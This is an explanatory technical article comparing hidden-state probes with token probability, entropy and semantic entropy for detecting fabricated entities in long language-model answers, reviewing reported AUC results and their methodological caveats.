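# What hidden-state probes add to token probabilities and entropy in detecting fabricated text

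## Token scores, hidden states and how detectors are compared

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Some of this text is false, and much of the false material consists of fabricated entities, which are invented names, dates, numbers or citations that outside sources do not support. The more familiar term, hallucination, is looser. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, notes that the word now covers "almost every kind of being wrong".

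While a model writes, a detector can look for signs of fabrication with little extra compute, using either scores based on the model's token probabilities or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Probes usually do better on long answers, but it is unclear why. The activations may hold information that the output scores lack. Probes may also do better because they are trained on labelled errors and the output scores are not, or because the published comparisons used weak output scores.

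### From hidden state to sampled token

After writing "She was born on", a model looks up the last token, "on", in a table to get a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in a typical model of seven or eight billion parameters). The vector then passes through the model's layers, about 32 in a model of that size, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "on" comes to reflect who "she" is. A feed-forward block then adds the result of a computation on that vector alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

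After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or a random draw from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats for the new token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model common in this literature, the last step converts a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into roughly 128,000 probabilities. These probabilities contain no more information than the hidden state, since each is a function of it, and the conversion can lose some of that information.

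### Scores from the output

A token score is any single number that comes from one such distribution. The simplest is the probability of the token the model actually produced, P(tᵢ), given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity written differently. For a single token, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, define it as

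PPLᵢ = exp(−log P(tᵢ)) = 1 / P(tᵢ)

so a token with probability 0.05 has perplexity 20. Over a longer text, perplexity averages the log-probabilities before taking the exponential. For one token there is nothing to average, and perplexity sorts tokens in exactly the order that low probability does. A comparison that includes both at this level has tested one signal, not two.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution and ignores which token came out of it:

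Hᵢ = −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads. With natural logarithms, an even split over 50 tokens gives log 50, or about 3.9. The same perplexity can occur with very different entropies. A sampled token with probability 0.02 has a perplexity of 50, however the remaining probability is distributed. The entropy is 3.9 if 49 other tokens have probability 0.02 each, but only about 0.1 if one other token has the remaining 0.98. Drawing the unlikely token in the second case is rare when the decoder samples conservatively. Obeso and colleagues generated their long answers at a temperature of 0.1, which concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens.

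Token probability and entropy both need only a single pass, and the model computes the distribution anyway, so they add almost no computation. But they mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper behind the OATML post, gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". These answers start with different tokens, so the entropy at the first token can be high even though the model would name the same city every time.

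Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures spread over meanings instead. The procedure samples several answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues) and puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other. It then takes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The original version computes p(c), the weight of group c, by adding the probabilities of the answers in it. A discrete version counts the answers in each group instead. If all ten samples name Paris, semantic entropy is zero. If they split five, three and two over different cities, it is about 1.03.

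Semantic entropy requires generating extra answers and comparing them, which OATML estimates brings the total to roughly ten times the computation of answering once. Long answers require even more, because each entity needs its own batch of samples. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before the entity, sampled ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and had GPT-4.1 judge which ones meant the same. Semantic entropy is therefore a slower and more computationally demanding alternative to the probe, and does not belong in the same class as token probability.

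Semantic entropy also, by construction, misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer.

### Linear probes

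A probe starts from the hidden state. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The vector hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at one layer, w holds one weight for each entry of hᵢ, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps the weighted sum w · hᵢ, plus b, to a value between 0 and 1. Obeso and colleagues use the layer 95% of the way up, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, training the probe fits only 4,097 numbers and leaves the language model unchanged. They also train a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the earlier layers. These adapters change the model's computation, so a good result from this version is weaker evidence about what the original hidden states contained.

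The probability of token i comes from the distribution at the previous position, before the model has processed token i, whereas the hidden state hᵢ comes from token i's own position, after the model has processed it. The probe's input therefore covers one more token than the token score does, an offset that is easy to overlook.

Unlike a token score, a probe needs labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues had models answer thousands of fact-seeking prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to settle on the available information. The researchers count the last two labels as fabricated, so some "fabricated" entities are only ones Claude could not confirm. A human annotator independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of cases.

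Each token in an entity takes that entity's label, and tokens outside any entity are labeled negative. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy between scores and labels, a standard penalty that grows as a score moves away from its label. Tokens inside entities get ten times the weight of other tokens, which would otherwise dominate training.

Giving a whole span one label is crude. In "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and it makes little sense to penalise the probe for a low score on "born". The loss therefore has two parts:

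L = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on the highest-scoring token of each entity)

The weight ω increases from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the probe is trained to give at least one token in each fabricated entity a high score and every token in each supported entity a low score. The evaluation also uses the highest token score in each entity, so the probe is tuned for the quantity on which it is evaluated, while token probabilities and entropy are not.

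This line of work goes back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on hidden activations to separate true sentences from false ones. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They also found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are, so probability alone is a poor guide to truth.

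### Scoring an entity and comparing detectors

These token-level scores have to be reduced to one score per entity. The span-max rule takes the highest score of any token in the entity. Most entities are short. Obeso and colleagues found a median length of five tokens in one set of Llama-3.1-8B answers. The table below gives a worked example for a four-token date, "14 March 1962", using invented numbers.

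| Token | Probability | Perplexity | Entropy | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 0.22 |
| March | 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 62 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| **Span-max** | | **20.0** | **3.1** | **0.74** |

The maximum perplexity comes from "62", the least likely token, and the maximum entropy comes from "14", where the distribution was widest. Averaging would have given an entropy of 1.95, pulled down by the near-certain "19". Span-max is meant to avoid this dilution, but it gives a long entity more chances to produce one high score, whatever its content. Some of the entropy at "14" may also come from a choice of format, since "March 14" would have stated the same date, and under span-max one such token can decide the score of the whole entity.

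To see how well a detector separates fabricated from supported entities, we can treat the date above as fabricated and group it with five more entities, also invented for this example.

| Entity | Label | Entropy (span-max) | Probe score (span-max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the date) | fabricated | 3.1 | 0.74 |
| B | fabricated | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| C | fabricated | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| D | supported | 2.3 | 0.52 |
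| E | supported | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| F | supported | 0.4 | 0.09 |

Papers usually compare detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the three fabricated entities (A, B and C) and three supported ones (D, E and F) make nine pairs. On entropy, A scores higher than all three supported entities, B scores higher than E and F, and C scores higher than only F. The fabricated entity therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. On the probe score, it scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

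Entity C accounts for most of the entropy score's poor performance. It is fabricated, but the model's distributions were narrow throughout, so it is an example of a confident error.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare entropy with a probe even though their scores, such as 3.1 and 0.74, are on different scales. But it also averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no one would use because they flag half of all the correct entities. Papers therefore often add the recall at a fixed false-positive rate, commonly 10%. This is the share of fabricated entities the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. Six entities are too few for that, since one false alarm among the three supported entities is already 33%. With no false alarms, entropy catches only A, a recall of one third, while the probe catches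 A and B.

At a given false-positive rate, a detector's recall affects how many of its flags are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are fabricated. A 10% false-positive rate produces 80 false alarms among the 800 genuine entities. A detector with a recall of 0.65 also flags 130 fabricated entities, so 62% of its flags are correct. With a recall of 0.30, it flags only 60 fabricated entities, and 57% of its flags are wrong.

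### Levels of access

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between and can include both sampling probabilities and some inner activations, so token scores and probes could fall in the same category. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, is more useful for comparing the two because it classes sampled text as black-box, token probabilities as grey-box and hidden states as white-box.

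| Detector | Input | Further answers to sample | Labelled examples | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, perplexity | Probability of the produced token | None | None | Grey-box |
| Entropy | Full next-token distribution | None | None | Grey-box |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | About ten | None | Black-box if it counts answers, grey-box if it weights them by probability |
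| Linear probe | Hidden state | None | Thousands of annotated answers | White-box |

Calculating entropy exactly requires slightly more access than the grey-box label suggests. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens at each step gives their exact probabilities, but this is enough only to approximate the entropy.

A detector that needs more access to the model can need less computation per answer. Liang and colleagues describe the choice between semantic entropy and a probe as a trade-off between the computation used for sampling and the labels and training a probe requires. Once trained, a linear probe needs the model's activations, but it runs in the same forward pass that produces the text and adds almost no computation. Semantic entropy is slow but can work on text alone. Farquhar and colleagues ran the discrete version on GPT-4 when OpenAI exposed neither its output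 probabilities nor its hidden states. Without the hidden states, they could not run their own hidden-state baseline on that model.

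## Results on fabricated entities in long answers

Most of the evidence for probes on long answers comes from one set of experiments, published by Obeso and colleagues in September 2025. They compared linear and LoRA probes with entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy on the same answers. A later study of a different model reports a much wider gap between probes and the other measures, but the change of model probably explains little of the difference.

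### Prompts and labels

Half of the long-form test prompts come from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking questions. LongFact questions often get vague answers, so Obeso and colleagues also wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. Most of its prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication in herpesviruses. About 1,000 others ask for research summaries with references, 500 for biographies, and 500 for the facts of landmark US court cases. The researchers used only famous cases because models often refused to answer about obscure ones, which left little to label. Each prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible.

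These prompts push models towards fabrication, so fabricated entities are probably more common here than in everyday use. This does not directly change the AUC, but where fabrication is rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms.

For each of the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers collected 8,000 long answers and one or two thousand short trivia answers for training. They also collected 2,000 long answers from each of three other models. They trained each Llama model's probe on the whole pool of about 25,000 answers, so more than half of its training text came from other models. On that text, the hidden states reflect how the Llama model processes another model's claim rather than how it generates its own.

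Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the labels for both training and testing, so labeling errors affect both. To measure those errors, the researchers had a language model paraphrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 small mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

Claude correctly labelled every altered span it picked out as an entity. It missed only the errors it did not pick out, and in real answers those would drop out of the test. False alarms would stay in and limit the score of even a perfect detector. If 400 of 1,000 entities are fabricated and the error rates from the Wikipedia test carry over, Claude would mark 322 fabricated entities and 95 genuine ones as fabricated. A perfect detector could not distinguish those 95 from the other genuine entities, so its AUC against Claude's labels would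 be about 0.89.

The LoRA probes score between 0.89 and 0.93 on these two prompt sets. Perhaps this is because the labels are cleaner on real answers than on doctored Wikipedia text, or because fabrication is more common than 40%. But the probes may also have learned which claims Claude tends to doubt. Claude was instructed to be sceptical of obscure claims and to mark them as unsettled if it could not confirm them, and a trained probe can detect obscurity in ways raw entropy cannot. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabelled 224 of the answers, the probes' AUC rose by about 0.01. This suggests they had not just learned biases specific to Sonnet, though they may have learned biases that the two Claude models share.

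### Results on the two Llama models

Obeso and colleagues scored entropy, perplexity and the probes by span-max. To compute semantic entropy on trivia questions, they sampled ten fresh answers. The table gives the AUC before the slash and the recall at a 10% false-positive rate after it. HealthBench consists of medical questions not used in training, TriviaQA of short factual questions, and MATH of mathematics problems.

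| Test set | Llama model | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 / 0.36 | 0.742 / 0.29 | 0.719 / 0.27 | 0.854 / 0.59 | 0.894 / 0.68 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 / 0.30 | 0.712 / 0.30 | 0.714 / 0.39 | 0.867 / 0.65 | 0.905 / 0.72 |
| LongFact++ | 8B | 0.747 / 0.34 | 0.730 / 0.29 | 0.708 / 0.24 | 0.868 / 0.62 | 0.904 / 0.71 |
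| LongFact++ | 70B | 0.731 / 0.34 | 0.739 / 0.37 | 0.676 / 0.29 | 0.894 / 0.70 | 0.927 / 0.78 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 / 0.20 | 0.665 / 0.25 | 0.654 / 0.24 | 0.856 / 0.58 | 0.896 / 0.68 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 / 0.24 | 0.647 / 0.24 | 0.604 / 0.26 | 0.873 / 0.65 | 0.906 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 / 0.75 | 0.938 / 0.86 | 0.910 / 0.75 | 0.918 / 0.76 | 0.965 / 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 / 0.50 | 0.842 / 0.55 | 0.810 / 0.55 | 0.948 / 0.86 | 0.983 / 0.95 |
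| MATH | 8B | 0.714 / 0.16 | 0.782 / 0.45 | 0.852 / 0.58 | 0.845 / 0.57 | 0.885 / 0.69 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 / 0.43 | 0.689 / 0.32 | 0.793 / 0.40 | 0.864 / 0.69 | 0.875 / 0.65 |

The linear probe does best in every comparison on long answers. On LongFact with the 70B model, it scores 0.867 against 0.712 for entropy, and at a 10% false-positive rate it detects 65% of the fabricated entities, compared with 30% for entropy. Its lead over the better of the two token scores varies a lot, and is 0.09 on LongFact with the 8B model and 0.23 on HealthBench with the 70B model.

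The probe's lead over token scores is larger on HealthBench than on LongFact, almost entirely because the token scores are weaker there. Entropy falls from 0.712 on LongFact to 0.647 on HealthBench, while the 70B probe scores about the same on both (0.867 and 0.873). The probe was not trained on HealthBench prompts, so its performance does not depend only on the style of its training questions. But its training data included plenty of medical material from LongFact++, and the same procedure produced the training and HealthBench labels.

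### Where the linear probe does not win

With the 8B model, entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, at 0.938 to 0.918, and its recall is ten points higher. On MATH, semantic entropy scores 0.852 to the probe's 0.845, a difference too small to mean much with 500 problems.

Obeso and colleagues chose their TriviaQA questions in a way that helps the output scores. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They did not filter the long answers this way. If a model gets a question right five times out of five, its distribution over answers is probably narrow, so nearly all the correct answers in the TriviaQA test are easy cases for entropy.

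The MATH comparison puts entropy at a greater disadvantage. MATH solutions contain no labelled entities, so the token score for a solution was the highest score of any token in it, and one uncertain choice of wording could decide the result. The probe's score was also the highest in the solution, but the probe had been trained to give low scores to tokens outside fabricated entities. Semantic entropy used only the final answers of ten new attempts.

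Token scores have a different problem in long answers. A trivia question fixes the subject of the answer, but in a biography the model also chooses which fact to mention next. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that says an actress is known for "appearing in films such as". Several titles would be correct here, so each gets a modest probability and the entropy is high even though the model is making nothing up. Semantic entropy does not solve this problem, because ten continuations could name ten different real films and would count as ten different meanings. This may be why semantic entropy does no better than plain entropy on LongFact.

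The results also differ by model size. On TriviaQA, entropy's detection score drops from 0.938 with the 8B model to 0.842 with the 70B model, while the linear probe's rises from 0.918 to 0.948. The larger model may make more of its mistakes confidently. But each model was tested on its own filtered set of questions, so the scores are not directly comparable across models.

### What the LoRA probe can and cannot show

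In their abstract, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for the LoRA probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. The LoRA adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads, so only the linear probe's AUC of 0.87 measures how well fabricated entities can be detected from the original hidden states.

The adapters also made the model worse in the setting used for the main results. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the adapted 8B model won 34% of head-to-head comparisons with the original on general answers, where 50% would be parity. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Training with a different penalty, on the divergence between the original and adapted output distributions, avoided this damage. The adapted model then won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.890 on LongFact, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe.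 A LoRA probe can therefore be a good practical detector while leaving the output nearly unchanged.

Even the best probes are far from reliable. In one test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the researchers stopped Llama-3.3-70B and had it decline to answer whenever a LoRA probe's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it answered fell from 76% to 19%. It lost more than half of its correct answers along with most of its wrong ones. The researchers did not run the same test with an entropy threshold.

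### The missing comparisons

Obeso and colleagues compared a probe trained on 25,000 annotated answers with scores that required no training. A small classifier could use several output numbers for each entity, such as the entropy at its first token, its lowest token probability, its average entropy and its length. They did not train such a classifier or build a detector that combines the probe score with the token scores. They did fine-tune the models to judge their own sentences, but this helped little. The results therefore show that a trained probe beats single untrained scores, but not how much of the difference comes from the hidden states.

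One of their own experiments suggests that the training labels matter a great deal. When linear probes for the 8B model were trained only on trivia answers, they scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, at every training set size. Both kinds of probe used the same hidden states. If the long-answer probes in that experiment did about as well as the one in the table, the trivia-trained probes scored around 0.75, roughly the same as perplexity (0.76), which needs no training. A probe trained on the wrong kind of labels may therefore have no advantage over perplexity on long answers.

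The evidence that probes outperform entropy and perplexity comes from only two models, both in the Llama family. Linear probes also work outside that family, scoring between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B after training on only 2,000 answers each. But the results for these three models include no token scores for comparison.

### A second study with baselines near chance

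Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-7B in December 2025. They used LongFact answers with the same kind of labels and trained both linear probes and MLP probes, which are small neural networks with several layers. Their AUCs look very different:

| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Linear probe | MLP probe |
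|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| HealthBench | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Entropy does no better than chance on LongFact. On TriviaQA its AUC is 0.31, so far below chance that reversing the score would give 0.69. In the other study, entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Switching to another model of similar size is unlikely to explain this gap, which more likely comes from how the two studies computed their numbers.

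The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the results use different units of counting. Liang and Wang describe their metrics as token-level, whereas the Llama results use span-max. In the invented date "14 March 1962", the near-certain "19" does not affect the span-max score, but a token-level AUC counts it as a fabricated token that entropy failed to flag.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which annotators marked every unsupported passage. The answers came from three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. Entropy and perplexity detected the first token of an unsupported passage with an AUC close to 0.8, but later tokens with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. Once a model has begun a false passage, it seems to generate the following tokens with little uncertainty. A pooled AUC averages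 over all the positive tokens, so in a passage of seven tokens, about the median length in their data, one token at 0.8 and six at 0.52 would give 0.56.

That explains most of the drop in entropy's AUC, but not why it falls below 0.5. Sentence position could explain some of the remaining drop. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probabilities, however, are low at the start of a sentence, where many words could fit, and rise towards the end. If a token-level evaluation includes ordinary words outside entities, token scores will tend to rate harmless openings as more suspect than false details, which could push the AUC below chance.

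The same way of counting would inflate a probe's score, because a trained probe can learn to give ordinary words low scores. The reported results are consistent with this. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.838 on LongFact with span-max, while Liang and Wang report 0.902 for the same model. High token-level scores are also unusual. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes generally score lower at locating individual tokens than at classifying whole responses.

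The training procedure might also explain the baselines' poor results. Liang and Wang mask the labels of any span that contains a token with very low probability, which they say reduces noise and stabilises training. If the mask were also applied during evaluation, it would remove the entities that perplexity is best at catching and make the baselines look artificially bad. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but it would be the first thing to check in the code.

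Two other possible causes explain less of the token scores' poor performance. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the HealthBench and TriviaQA answers, so on those sets the scores measure how unlikely another model's text is under Qwen. But the scores also fail on LongFact, where Qwen wrote the answers. An off-by-one error, in which the code reads the distribution for the next token instead of the current one, would also weaken entropy and perplexity.

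Slips in the paper make errors of this kind more plausible. The accuracy column repeats the AUC to four decimal places in all eight probe rows, and the entropy baseline appears as "semantic entropy" in the discussion. The study is decent evidence that probes can find fabricated entities in Qwen's answers, but poor evidence that token scores are useless. Its gap of 0.39 between entropy and the linear probe on LongFact should not be compared with the gaps of 0.09 to 0.23 for the Llama models.

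### Token scores that use context

Entropy and perplexity are the simplest token scores, but researchers have proposed several others designed to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Yeh and colleagues tested three of these on HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 and divided into 18,785 units, 15% of which are false. The labels are based on an earlier dataset, for which each biography's claims were checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mapped those claims onto the text, and Yeh and colleagues corrected the result by hand.

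Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks at the alternatives the model considered at each position. A separate language-inference model decides whether each alternative means the same as the chosen token, contradicts it, or does neither. The score is then

CCPᵢ = −log [ P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)) ]

Suppose the model writes "film" with probability 0.3, and its alternatives are "movie" at 0.3, "play" at 0.1 and an unrelated continuation at 0.3. The plain negative log-probability is −log 0.3, or 1.20. CCP adds "film" and "movie" together and drops the unrelated continuation, which gives −log(0.6/0.7), or 0.15. The CCP score is low because "film" and "movie" mean the same thing and together hold most of the remaining probability.

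The second method, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed. The third, Focus, scores only keywords such as names, nouns and numbers. For each keyword, it adds two measures of uncertainty, after adjusting for how common the words are. It then adds part of the scores of earlier tokens, using the model's attention weights, so that a detail that depends on a doubtful name gets a higher score too.

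The preprint of *HalluEntity* (2025) reports these results with Llama3-8B as the scoring model. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector has fewer false alarms among its top-ranked items. Guessing would give about 0.15.

| Score | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 |
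| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Focus performed much better than plain entropy and was the best method with all 17 scoring models. The choice of score mattered much more than model size, which usually changed the result by less than 0.01. These results at first seem to weaken the case for probes, because if a better formula can raise a token-based score from 0.57 to 0.78, then entropy and perplexity were weak baselines.

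But much of the improvement probably comes from knowing which words are keywords, which would help little on the Llama tests. HalluEntity's units include ordinary words like "is" and "to", which are rarely false. According to *HalluEntity*, about 31% of proper nouns, 34% of other nouns and 36% of numbers are false, but only 12% of prepositions. By a rough calculation from its published rates, a rule that flagged every noun, name and number and nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.64, higher than entropy's, without using any probabilities. The Llama tests score only entities that Claude had picked out, and most of those are names, dates and numbers.

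The error analysis is consistent with these results. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus flags many correct names as well as false ones, because the uncertainty scores it uses are high for names in general. SAR has the opposite weakness and misses many false names. For example, it gives "Santa" in "Santa Cruz" a low weight because removing one of the two words barely changes the meaning of the text. Passing uncertainty forward helped Focus catch false details late in a sentence, but it also caused more false alarms there.

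Focus needs attention weights, which are available only with access to the model's internals, so it is also not a pure output score. SAR and CCP need only token probabilities and a second, smaller model.

Differences in set-up also make the HalluEntity numbers hard to compare with the Llama ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies and other models scored them, so a low probability could just mean that Llama would have phrased things differently. The scores are also averages over each unit's tokens, whereas span-max would have kept the peak that Snel and Oh found at the first token. Both choices probably lowered entropy's score, which may be why it is 0.57 here and over 0.7 on LongFact. Nobody seems to have run Focus, SAR or CCP on LongFact, or a linear probe on HalluEntity. Either experiment would be more informative than any comparison across the two datasets.

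### Results from 2026

Newer detectors have only slightly raised the best AUC on HalluEntity. *Enoki* (2026) reports 0.776 for GPT-5.2 prompted to find the errors, and 0.797 for its own system, which extracts facts from the text and verifies each one using a 120-billion-parameter model. Focus had reached 0.78 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The areas under the precision-recall curve differ more, at 0.37 for GPT-5.2, 0.40 for Focus and 0.55 for Enoki. Fact-by-fact verification produces far fewer false alarms among its top-ranked items, but it requires much more computation than calculating a score from a single pass.

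Single-pass token scores have improved as well. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes the Calibrated Entropy Score, which puts the average and maximum of an answer's token entropies on a common scale and combines them. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it beat every other single-pass method that uses only the output, and it did about as well as methods that sample many answers. The score is computed over whole answers, so the result may not carry over to individual entities in a biography. But the result shows that the average and the maximum contain different information, and the Llama comparison used only the maximum.

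Probes have become more elaborate. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends and another to judge whether it is fabricated, with small attention-based networks in place of a linear layer. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) still uses linear probes, but trains separate ones to detect invented authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs in citations. Neither paper settles how probes compare with good token scores, and no published study from 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison on long answers from newer models. The best evidence that probes outperform token scores still comes from two Llama models released in 2024.

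## What it means for hidden states to add information

A model computes its logits from its last hidden state, so that state must hold at least as much information as the logits. This is a possible explanation for the Llama results, but we can't infer from it how much more a detector can extract from the hidden state. By the same reasoning, the plain text must hold at least as much information as either, because the model computes both from it.

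### Why more information is not enough

A model's hidden states are a deterministic function of the text so far, so anyone with the weights can recompute them. As *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out, training a probe selects one function of those states but adds no information. Hidden states are computed from the text, logits from the hidden states, and entropy from the logits. By the data processing inequality, each step can only keep or lose information about whether an entity is fabricated.

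By this standard, hidden states can carry at most as much information as the text, and they almost certainly carry all of it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token with probability one. The proof assumes smooth components, randomly drawn starting weights and ordinary gradient training. It treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the weights. A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Their algorithm rebuilds a prompt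 from its hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until one produces the right state.

In this sense the text of an answer already contains everything a probe could find, but a detector given only the text would have to redo much of the model's computation to extract it. How much computation each input leaves for the detector therefore matters, as does how much information each step towards a token score permanently discards.

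### What a token score leaves out

Some of the information loss comes from reducing a whole distribution to one number. Suppose a model is about to write a date and splits its probability evenly between "14" and "March". The split may reflect only two ways of formatting the right date. If the split is between "March" and "May", the month itself is uncertain. In both cases, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the chosen token has probability 0.5. The full distribution shows which tokens share the probability, and a trained classifier could use that.

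The full distribution in fact loses very little. Write W for the unembedding matrix, arranged with one row per vocabulary token, and h for the normalised final hidden state. The logits are then

ℓ = W h

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this equation to study OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from outside. They collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions and checked how many were linearly independent. The count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. Since faulty outputs can only inflate it, and hidden sizes are usually powers of two, they put the hidden size at 4,096. The vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the logits supply 100,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. If the columns of W are linearly independent, only one hidden state fits:

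h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀℓ

Having probabilities instead of logits makes almost no difference. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability recovers the logits up to such a constant.

Any linear probe on the normalised final state, w · h, is therefore also a weighted sum of the logits, with weights W(WᵀW)⁻¹w. Someone with complete distributions and enough labelled examples could in principle train the same detector without access to the hidden states. Combined with Nikolaou and colleagues' result, this also means that one complete distribution, at unlimited precision, would almost identify the entire preceding text. The amount of information in this sense is a poor guide to what a detector can use.

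An interface that returns only the top 20 token probabilities doesn't provide enough information to calculate the others. Finlayson and colleagues showed that about 4,096 probabilities are enough, once the user has collected enough complete distributions to map the space they lie in. Twenty probabilities leave thousands of dimensions undetermined, constrained only by the fact that every other token is less likely than the twentieth. Some interfaces let users raise the logits of chosen tokens, which reveals the missing probabilities a few at a time. With five probabilities per call, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that one complete distribution would take 20,000 calls, or about 800 after mapping the space. Even at 800 calls per token, a 500-token answer would take 400,000 calls.

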